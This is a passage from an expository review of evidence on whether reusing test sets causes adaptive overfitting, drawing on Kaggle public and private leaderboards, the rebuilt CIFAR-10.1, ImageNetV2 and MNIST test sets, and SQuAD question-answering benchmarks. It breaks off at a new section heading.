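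The null model also assumes that each submission gets its own random split, but all submissions to a contest share one. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that many competitors had trained similar models with the same standard software. If the public part happens to be slightly easier for such models than the private part, thousands of entries show the same gap and their p-values bunch together.

Blum and Hardt had already seen entries move together like this in Kaggle's Photo Quality contest. They randomly split its private data in half 20 times and compared the scores of the 50 leading entries on the two halves. In any one split, most of the 50 did better on the same half. The entries also scored slightly better on the contest's actual private data than on its public data, but the difference was within one standard deviation of what the random splits produced.

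The whole Allstate gap is harder to explain this way. After allowing 0.4 points for selection, about 0.6 points remain, and a shared shift of that size would be two and a half standard deviations. Probably either the leaders overfit a little or the split was slightly non-random.

In comments published by the conference, one reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues thought it should conclude more precisely that the p-values are strong evidence that overfitting exists and the plots show that it is mild. Roelofs and colleagues instead concluded in the published paper that the accuracy contests show little to no sign of overfitting, though they added that their analysis cannot rule out every form. The reviewer's wording fits the p-values better, although similarities between submissions make the p-values weaker evidence. They all agreed that any overfitting was small. With 198,856 test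 items, as in the Allstate contest, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

### The five outliers

To compare contests, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the gap between public and private accuracy over all the submissions in each one. Most of the 34 averages lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread about evenly around zero, whereas adaptation would have pushed them above zero. Five contests had larger gaps.

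The worst was the robot surface contest with the non-random split. Another contest had a test set of about 4,000 magnetic recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people, so the effective test-set size was far below 4,000. The other three had very few items in one part of the test set. One had 90 in the public part, and the other two had 100 and 209 in the private part.

Gaps of several points can easily occur by chance with so few questions. Averaging over a thousand submissions hardly reduces these gaps, because the submissions all answer the same questions and similar models get the same ones wrong.

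Roelofs and colleagues did not treat these contests as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have made it larger. Nearly all the contests with large gaps were "in-class" competitions, which teachers set up for a course. The organisers may have checked these less carefully than the contests with prize money.

These are fair reasons not to count the five contests as proof of overfitting, but they don't show that small test sets are safe. In theory, reusing a test set does the most damage when there are many submissions and few items. Roelofs and colleagues also point out that a very small test set makes it easier to work out which items are public and then overfit to them. With a thousand or more submissions on 90 public items, luck and adaptation could both be large, and aggregate scores can't separate them. Without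 these contests, the reassuring results apply mainly to contests with large test sets.

### Where the 10,000-item suggestion comes from

The reviewer who wanted a more precise conclusion also asked for a plot of overfitting against test-set size and a recommended minimum size. In the published paper, Roelofs and colleagues plotted the average gap against the number of test items for the 32 accuracy contests whose test-set size they knew, and suggested that 10,000 items is a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They added that a reliable recommendation would need a broader investigation.

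The figure comes from one scatter plot with 32 points, so it should not be treated as a threshold. It counts the public and private parts together, so an organiser who makes 30% of 10,000 items public has only 3,000 in the public part. With that split and 80% accuracy, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from chance alone. Smaller test sets would show larger gaps in the plot even if nobody had adapted to the scores, so the suggestion at least partly reflects sampling error. It also assumes that the items are independent, which they were not in the contest with seven people.

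Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, interpret the same study differently, citing it as evidence that overfitting is less of a problem with at least several thousand test items. In *How to judge a competition*, Pavão examined how stable rankings are, using entries to the AutoDL Challenge, a contest in automated deep learning. Pavão re-ranked the entries on random samples of the test items, 5,000 times for each sample size. The rankings were unstable below 1,000 items, and on most of the datasets they had almost stopped changing by 10,000. This gives some independent support for the figure of several thousand, but the experiment measured sampling error and involved no adaptation to the test set.

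### Contests scored by other metrics

The 86 contests with other metrics showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In many of the plots, the points lay close to the diagonal, and the average gaps were mostly spread evenly around zero. A few contests had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues found possible reasons for these in the contests' descriptions and forums, such as a non-random split or a second stage with a different test set.

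Meta Kaggle holds only overall scores, which are not enough to compute error bars or p-values for the contests scored by AUC. With accuracy, the score and the number of items together give the number of mistakes, which is all the null model needs. AUC depends on how the model ranked every pair of positive and negative items, so two models with the same AUC can have quite different margins of error, and calculating those margins requires the individual predictions. The top 10% of submissions varied more in the AUC contests than the full set did, but nobody can tell from the published data whether that was overfitting or noise.

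The study leaves out regression, where a model predicts a number such as a price, for the same reason. A few very inaccurate predictions can dominate a regression score, and handling them properly requires the individual predictions. Two of the three reviewers mentioned the omission, and Roelofs and colleagues list regression among the open questions.

### Why rankings shake up

Kaggle competitors often judge overfitting by "shake-up", the change in rank when the private leaderboard replaces the public one. But ranks can change a lot even when everybody's score barely changes, so a team that falls 300 places has not necessarily tuned too hard to the public score.

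Suppose 500 teams are spread evenly over one percentage point of public accuracy, so that each tenth of a point covers 50 places. If two entries are equally good but disagree on 5% of the items, the difference between their scores on 3,000 public items has a standard error of 0.4 points. Chance alone could therefore separate them by about 200 places. This is why Roelofs and colleagues studied scores rather than ranks, although they did compare their results with an existing analysis of shake-up by a Kaggle community member. The two analyses mostly agreed on which contests had problems.

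Even large test sets leave some ranks in doubt. *Classifier uncertainty* examines a Kaggle contest to classify cell images, with roughly 15,000 private items. Given the sampling error in the private scores, the winner had a 93% chance of being the best entry, but the order from fourth place down was quite uncertain. The calculation probably overstates the doubt, because it treats each score separately even though all entries were scored on the same items. Still, prize money can depend on very small differences. In a contest Pavão describes, to detect wheat in photographs, the top three shared $15,000 and the fourth-placed entry missed out by 0.0001.

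Pavão argues that organisers can overfit too, when they pick a winner from a large field using a noisy ranking, and this is winner's bias on the private leaderboard. *Filtering participants improves generalization in competitions and benchmarks* gives evidence of this bias from several contests, and finds that organisers can reduce it by holding a trial round and admitting only the better entrants to the final.

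Overfitting does sometimes cause a fall in rank. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes a competitor who overfitted about as deliberately as is possible without submitting random answers. The competitor's program resubmitted automatically five times a day, the platform's limit, with slightly different settings each time. Keeping the luckiest result put the competitor first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the private one.

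A more extreme case comes from a contest on human papillomavirus (HPV). *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* reports that the team that led the public leaderboard with a perfect AUC of 1.0 finished last on the private one with 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The organisers blamed overfitting and may well be right, but we can't tell from one result how much of the perfect score came from repeated tuning and how much from luck on a small number of patients.

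Moves in the other direction can be even larger. In a Kaggle contest on tracing blood vessels in scans of human kidneys, the second-place team rose 1,022 places. According to *Vasculature segmentation in 3D hierarchical phase-contrast tomography images of human kidneys*, the team scored 0.04 on the public part and 0.755 on the private part. The paper describes the entry as highly overfitted to the private test set, which is odd because the team had no private scores to fit. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap either, so the two parts must have differed in a way that greatly affected this model's performance. The winner led both leaderboards, but its score also changed, falling from 0.898 to 0.774.

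### What later contests add

The study's data end in 2019. Bönisch and Losaria used a different measure on contests up to the middle of 2025. They divided the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores by the contest's range of public scores, then averaged the results. Apart from a few extreme contests, the average was about 5 to 10%. If public accuracies in a contest ranged from 50% to 90%, this would be a difference of 2 to 4 percentage points.

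These figures aren't comparable with the earlier averages near zero, so the difference between them isn't evidence that overfitting has grown. Bönisch and Losaria count a rise and a fall of the same size alike, so luck in either direction adds to their average, whereas Roelofs and colleagues let rises and falls cancel out. The range in the denominator also depends on the worst entry, so one very bad submission makes everyone else's gap look small. At most, the figures show that public scores did not generally become useless after 2019.

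The extreme cases are more informative. At the end of 2021, entrants in one contest had to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from MRI scans, with only about 310 samples. Their scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random submissions, so the public rankings were largely luck. The largest spike, in early 2024, came from the trading firm Optiver's contest to forecast the closing prices of stocks. Public scores on a fixed set of data approached perfection, but private scores, which were based on real prices after submissions had closed, improved only slightly.

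Two papers from 2026 give scores for whole contests. One of them, *KohakuRAG*, describes a system for answering questions from documents. It reports that 43 of 66 teams in one contest scored lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one, with an average change of −0.0106. Teams with higher public scores tended to fall further (a correlation of −0.39). The paper attributes the falls to teams choosing settings that suited the public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but the correlation would be negative even if no team had done this, because good luck on the public questions raises a team's public score and also makes a larger drop likely.

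The drops were larger in a contest for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public scores with scores from a hidden final phase. On the planning track, the average for 20 teams dropped from 54.0 to 42.7. On the execution track, the average for 13 teams barely changed, but the public scores did not predict the hidden ones at all. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

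Those scores equal 8/11, 5/11 and 7/11, which is consistent with a test of 11 tasks. If so, the leader lost three tasks and the others gained two, which could easily happen by chance. The organisers had also picked each team's best public submission for the final phase, so some drop was likely from winner's bias. The 11-point drop in planning is harder to explain this way, but a slightly harder set of hidden tasks would explain it as well as overfitting would.

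### Medical contests and other platforms

Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared evaluation noise with the winner's lead in eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle. They measured noise as the spread of the differences between public and private scores, and the lead as the winner's margin over an entry at the edge of the top 10%. The noise was larger than the lead in five contests. In a sixth, on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner's lead. The winner had a clear lead in the other two.

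They call the sixth case overfitting, though they also say that differences between the two datasets can cause a systematic shift like this. Their results don't contradict the larger study, because a gap of a point or less is small next to a model's overall accuracy but can be larger than the spread in scores among the top 50 teams. Public scores are usually reliable enough to show whether models have improved over a contest, but often not to show which of two leading models is better.

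There is much less evidence from outside Kaggle. Roelofs and colleagues suggested looking at the platforms CodaLab and EvalAI. In a 2012 contest run from its own website, entrants wrote programs to trace nerve cells in microscope images. The organisers computed the leaderboard from 10 of the 30 test images and kept the scores on the other 20 private. *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* compares the two scores throughout the contest, including a phase after the original deadline, and finds no overfitting. This is only one contest, but its result agrees with Kaggle's.

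Nearly all these contests had a private leaderboard, so the findings may not apply to contests without one. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024), a guide for organisers, says that leaderboard overfitting seems to have largely disappeared since contests began to choose winners in a separate final phase. A final phase stops an inflated public score from winning the prize. It can also discourage competitors from overfitting to the public leaderboard, because they have little to gain from it when they expect a hidden test.

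Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether common practices such as limiting test-set reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle's competitors had daily submission limits and knew that a hidden score would decide the result. Without contests that lacked both safeguards for comparison, the small gaps between public and private scores are as consistent with the safeguards working as with their being unnecessary.

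### The trouble with non-random splits

Another reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues liked it but objected to setting aside contests with non-random splits. In the reviewer's example, the contest with recordings from seven people, the organisers had put each person's recordings entirely in either the public or the private part. The reviewer thought this was right because anyone who uses such a model will want it to work on new people, and a random split would have given scores that were too high. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when the public and private sets are similar but not quite random draws from the same source.

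Pavão likewise advises organisers to keep all of a patient's images in one part of the data when there are many images from each patient. If the organiser shuffles all the images together, a model can do well by recognising patients it has already seen. In forecasting contests, Kaggle usually splits the data by date, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains.

The M5 forecasting competition shows what the reviewer was worried about. Entrants predicted 28 days of Walmart sales, first for a public period and then for a later, private one. Bönisch and Losaria recount that many leading teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. The adjustment seemed reasonable because sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, but that pattern did not hold in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply in the private rankings,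 while others that had not adjusted their forecasts rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

Adapting to the public scores hurt the teams because the data changed. If Kaggle had divided the same days at random between the public and private parts, the multiplier would have helped on both, and the contest would have looked free of overfitting. A random split can detect adaptation to chance features of the public items, but not to features that all the items share and next month's data will lack.

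Roelofs and colleagues had good reason to leave such contests out, since without a random split they could not tell adaptation from a difference between the two sources. Their main result therefore doesn't cover contests where both occur, and much practical use of machine learning is closer to those. They interpreted the outliers as a sign that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse. In a doctoral thesis, *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs goes further and calls distribution shift the true concern, based on the Kaggle records and new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection.

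## What happened when researchers rebuilt well-known test sets?

Unlike Kaggle contests, research benchmarks have no deadline and no private scores. For about a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The labels were public, and researchers could score their models as often as they liked. If reuse does serious harm anywhere, it should show up here. Without private scores to compare against, the obvious check was to collect new images and run the old models on them.

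### CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Its makers chose them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million very small images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword, because the mix of keywords in a class can be odd. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber".

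The researchers then collected new pictures for the same keywords in the same proportions. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and followed their instructions to pick about 9,000 candidates. Another removed unclear images, and the team also discarded near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. The finished set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. Nobody ran a classifier on the pictures until the set was complete, so existing models could not have influenced the selection.

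For ImageNet, the team rebuilt the validation set, since most papers use it as their test set. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them in much the same way as ImageNet's makers had. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On both new sets, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point.

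Every model lost accuracy on the rebuilt test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model lost 6 points even on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if any of five guesses is right. That drop is equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the top ImageNet model fell only to third. Straight lines, in percentages, describe the results well:

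CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

### Why the slopes matter

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new one. The 95% confidence intervals for this slope, 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet, both lie above 1. If later, more heavily tuned models had scored higher because of adaptive overfitting, their accuracy would have kept rising on the old images but levelled off on the new ones, and the slope would have fallen below 1.

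A slope above 1 does not necessarily mean that newer models cope better with new data. A model with 98% accuracy gets very few images wrong, so a slightly harder test set costs it fewer points than it costs a model with 85%. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this effect. Suppose that the difficulty τ of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its average accuracy is then

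accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to accuracies puts them on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Half a unit takes a classifier from 50% to 69%, or from 98% to 99.5%. On this scale accuracy is a straight-line function of skill. For an old test set with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂², the skill cancels out, leaving

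Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, u is 1 and every classifier drops by the same distance on the probit scale. Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but straight lines did fit their data better on the probit scale. The last column below converts some of their results to it.

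| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
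| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, a method from before deep learning lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and the best network lost 2.9, but the two drops are nearly equal on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Equal drops are what one would expect if the new images were a bit harder, and they suggest that overfitting grew little, if at all, over the years. On ImageNet, the drop on this scale is slightly larger for newer models. For the best model, the extra 0.04 amounts to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, not much more than the margin of error.

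The slope cannot rule out the possibility that reuse inflated every model's old score by the same amount. If reuse had added 5 points to each score, every model's drop would be 5 points larger, but the slope would stay the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this. Testing for it would probably take new data drawn at random from the same pool as the old test set. The researchers recommend that makers of future benchmarks keep such a "super hold-out" hidden for several years.

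Recht and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test images were near-duplicates of training images, but for a model with 93% accuracy this explained only 0.6 points of a drop of over 8. Retuning a network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest 5% or so of each test set, and on average did 0.8 points better on the new images. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. So the difference between the two sets was hard to detect, even though it lowered common models' accuracy by 8 points. The researchers suspected that small variations in how people had chosen the images caused the drop.

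### Selection frequency

They could test this suspicion on ImageNet. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw a grid of 48 images and the name of a class, and clicked on the images that belonged to that class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it. Images with a high selection frequency tend to show the object clearly.

Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same candidate images. MatchedFrequency, the version behind the results above, follows the original set's distribution of selection frequencies in each class. Threshold0.7 is a sample of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and TopImages contains the ten most-selected images in each class.

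| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The researchers had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points across them. That is roughly the accuracy range of all the convolutional networks they tested that beat AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. A new test set can make a model look several years better or worse depending on how clearly the pictures show the objects in them.

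It remained puzzling that accuracy was almost 12 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on the original images. The MatchedFrequency images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly higher than the original images' 0.71 in the same experiment, so they should have been no harder if selection frequency measures difficulty.

### The correction by Engstrom and colleagues

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found an error in the matching, which they explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone who wants fair coins that "match" the rigged ones flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The records of these coins are identical to those of the rigged ones, so rechecking them would never reveal the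 mistake, but on the next ten flips the fair coins will land tails about half the time.

Selection frequencies have the same problem because each was measured with only about ten workers. An image that 60% of all workers would select can easily be selected by eight out of ten. The candidates from Flickr probably included many such images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already screened most of them out. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 80% is therefore likely to have a lower true frequency than an ImageNet image with the same measurement. Each image's measured frequency is correct on average, but choosing images by this measurement favours those that scored too high by chance, much as winner's bias favours lucky entries on a leaderboard.

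Engstrom and colleagues solved a simplified version of the process exactly. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unscreened pool, where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in that pool. If α and β are both 2, as in their illustration, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each real image from both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder to recognise. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the researchers hired only workers with good records. To check that the new set-up had not caused the difference between the two sets, they repeated the matching on the first study's raw data, using only five workers per image. The drop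 in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

To correct the bias, they reweighted the new images to have the same selection frequencies as the old ones:

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with the measurements from 40 workers | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for the remaining noise (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
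| Estimating the distribution of true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last method, selection frequency explains about 8 of the 11.7 points. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6, but so could other differences between the two sets. For example, some workers click more readily than others, and the calculation does not adjust for this. The original images had also passed two rounds of screening, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

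The correction greatly reduces the largest penalty that all models could share, but it also weakens the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the slope falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. At the low end of that range, 0.92, a 25-point gain on the old test set would correspond to a 23-point gain on the new one. These numbers are consistent with mild overfitting that grew over time.

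The correction cannot explain the drop on CIFAR-10, where two researchers had picked the images by eye. Even on ImageNet, selection frequency is an imperfect guide to difficulty. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) finds that ResNet-50, a common network, is generally more accurate on classes with higher selection frequencies, but with exceptions. A photograph of several objects may be easy for people to approve and still hard for a model to learn from.

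### New labels for the old images

Some researchers kept the old photographs and replaced the labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a 2020 estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels. For example, a photograph may show a dog in a street, but the official label may name only one of the things in view.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' scores on the original labels with their scores on new, more careful labels. For the less accurate half of the models, the two scores rose together linearly. Among the better models the relationship weakened, and several models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels were therefore becoming a poorer guide to real improvement, which the ImageNetV2 results had not shown.

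Test-set reuse could have contributed to this, since tuning on a mislabelled test set favours models that reproduce its mistakes. But a model could also learn the habits of ImageNet's labellers from the training data, without anyone looking at a test score, and relabelling the same photographs can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### A check that needs no new images

The uncertainty about ImageNetV2 comes from having to collect new data, which may differ from the old. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, avoided this by using only the original test images. Their method works as follows:

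1. Take each image that the model classifies correctly and shift it by up to five pixels in each direction, looking for a position where the model gets it wrong. Leave misclassified images where they are.
2. Recalculate the error rate on the resulting images. Each error counts as 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of neighbouring images that the search would have moved to that exact position.
3. Compare this weighted error rate with the ordinary one.

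The weights correct for the bias introduced by searching for mistakes. If the model is independent of the test set, the two error rates are equal on average. A model fitted to the exact test images would make few errors on them but more on the shifted copies, so the rates would differ.

The method detected overfitting to the 1.27 million ImageNet training images with 99.9994% confidence. It detected none to the test images, with p-values of 0.96 for the VGG16 network and 1 for ResNet-50, which Werpachowski and colleagues had retrained 120 times. However, it also failed to detect overfitting to the training images when it used only about as many of them as there are test images. Since models certainly do fit their training images, the method was probably too weak at that sample size, and its result for the test set is only slight evidence against overfitting.

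### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gives a cleaner comparison. It was cited over 30,000 times in two decades, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in 1994 but released only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered them by starting from the original archive of handwriting and adjusting their image processing until their copies of the released digits were nearly identical to the official ones.

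This is close to the super hold-out that Recht and colleagues wanted, because the recovered digits come from the same source and nobody had tested a model on them for 25 years. To check that the reconstruction was accurate enough, Yadav and Bottou tested LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, and found an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on their own copies of them. They then ran a range of models on the recovered digits.

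| Model | Error on the 10,000 official test digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All the methods did worse on the recovered digits, by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. This looks like the shared penalty that the slope in the ImageNet study could not rule out, but it is small and may not all come from test-set reuse. The nearest-neighbour method has almost nothing to tune, and its error rate still rose by about a quarter of a point.

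Chance is another possible cause. For LeNet-5, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors if the digits are independent, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. But only 48 people wrote half of the official test digits, so the effective test-set size is smaller than 10,000 and chance could play a larger role. That half was also a consecutive block from the archive, so the official digits were not quite a random sample of the 60,000.

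Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing the test set does some damage, but much less than people had feared. The models ranked in almost the same order on the official digits as on the recovered ones, and the same model came first on both.

They attribute the stable ranking to testing all models on the same digits. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. If 40 digits are misclassified only by the first and 10 only by the second, we can be 95% confident that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. Individual error rates become unreliable after far fewer experiments. After 50, the first classifier's error rate is 2% with a margin of half a percentage point, which is too wide to distinguish it from the second.

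### New questions for SQuAD

These studies all concern images. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the test set for SQuAD, where a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers questions by picking out words from it. The main score, F1, measures how much those words overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

Researchers followed SQuAD's original procedure to write a new set of questions about Wikipedia articles and three more sets about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. SQuAD's leaderboard had required entrants to upload their programs, so the researchers could run over 100 of them exactly as submitted. For comparison, the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

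| Source of the passages | Questions | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The new Wikipedia questions test for adaptive overfitting because they come from the same source as the originals. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of it, since the scores followed a straight line and did not level off at the top. But the line's slope was 0.92, below 1, and the best model lost 2.7 points while one of the weaker ones lost 0.7. Overfitting that grew as models improved would produce this pattern, but the human results suggest that the new questions were just a little harder to answer perfectly. People matched the best model's score on the original questions and also lost 2.7 points on the new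 ones, even though they had not been tuned to the test set.

SQuAD also has a development set with public answers, which researchers used heavily to choose between models. Scores on it closely matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained them directly on the development set. Because the comparison could reveal such training, the close match for the other models is more convincing.

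The larger drops on Reddit and Amazon came from the change of text, since the team used the same procedure and the same pool of workers for all four sets. The team found that differences in answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little of the drop. People's scores fell by only about 3 points on the same questions.

The ranking of a hundred models mostly held, but it could still be wrong about which was best. XLNet, the leader on the original test set, lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times questions, far more than similar models, and fell to fifth on the Amazon reviews.

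### How far rankings survive larger changes

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this on a larger scale in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to modern networks, and tested each on familiar data and on data that differed from it. They fitted a straight line relating the two sets of scores on the probit scale. The R² values below give the share of the variation in scores on the different data that the line accounts for.

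| Change in the test data | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, which has the same classes but a different source | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
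| CIFAR-10 with random noise added to each pixel | 0.44 |

For the rebuilt test sets, a model's old score predicts its new one almost perfectly. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both scores but hardly ever moved the model off the line relating them. But these R² values cover models with very different accuracies. A contest organiser usually has to choose between a few entries with nearly equal scores, and a line that fits a thousand models well may not rank the top five correctly.

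The same study helps to explain the original drop on CIFAR-10. The team took models trained only on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version. These models did worse on the rebuilt set even though they had never been fitted to CIFAR-10, so its images must be somewhat harder. Their scores fell less than those of models trained on CIFAR-10, so part of the usual drop comes from fitting a model to CIFAR-10. This comparison can't show how much of that part is due to the training images and how much to tuning on test scores.

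The clearest failure was in medical imaging. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue samples, and the new samples come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

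Miller and colleagues use a simple model to explain when to expect a line. Two classes of data form two clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to any particular classifier, so the shift affects all classifiers almost equally. The line breaks down if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, because they can pick one that hurts some classifiers far more than others. It can also break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. The team tested this second prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 with the same pattern of variation as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

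Rankings can also hold when the training data changes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes ImageNot, a dataset designed as an alternative to ImageNet. Six well-known methods that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained and tested them on ImageNot. This compares ways of building a model, since each method is trained on the new data, while a finished model used on unfamiliar data is not.

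*LOVM* (2023) compares how finished image-text models rank on many datasets, and finds that the order changes clearly from one dataset to the next, which a single ranking by ImageNet score misses.

In the worst case, the model that scores higher on the original data does worse on new data. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each item has a shape, which is related to its true label, and a colour, which matches the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% of the time in the new data. A standard model learns to rely on colour and has 99% accuracy in training but 14% on the new data, while a model that uses only shape has about 85% on both. The simulation is deliberately extreme, and real data rarely reverse a cue so completely.

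*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can become negatively correlated under milder conditions, when some labels are wrong and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. To fit the wrong labels, a model has to rely on the irrelevant features. This may cause few errors on familiar data but many once those features change.

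*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting how well models will do after a shift fail when groups within the data have strong misleading cues, like the colour in the simulation. For images divided into groups without such cues, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was between 0.64 and 0.79.

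## Why has heavy reuse of test sets done so little damage?

In theory, a team that sees exact scores can ruin a test set after about as many submissions as the test set has items. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that researchers worldwide have trained more models than that on the popular image datasets. Yet the rebuilt test sets and Kaggle's private scores showed mild overfitting at most. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true.

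### Similar models make the same mistakes

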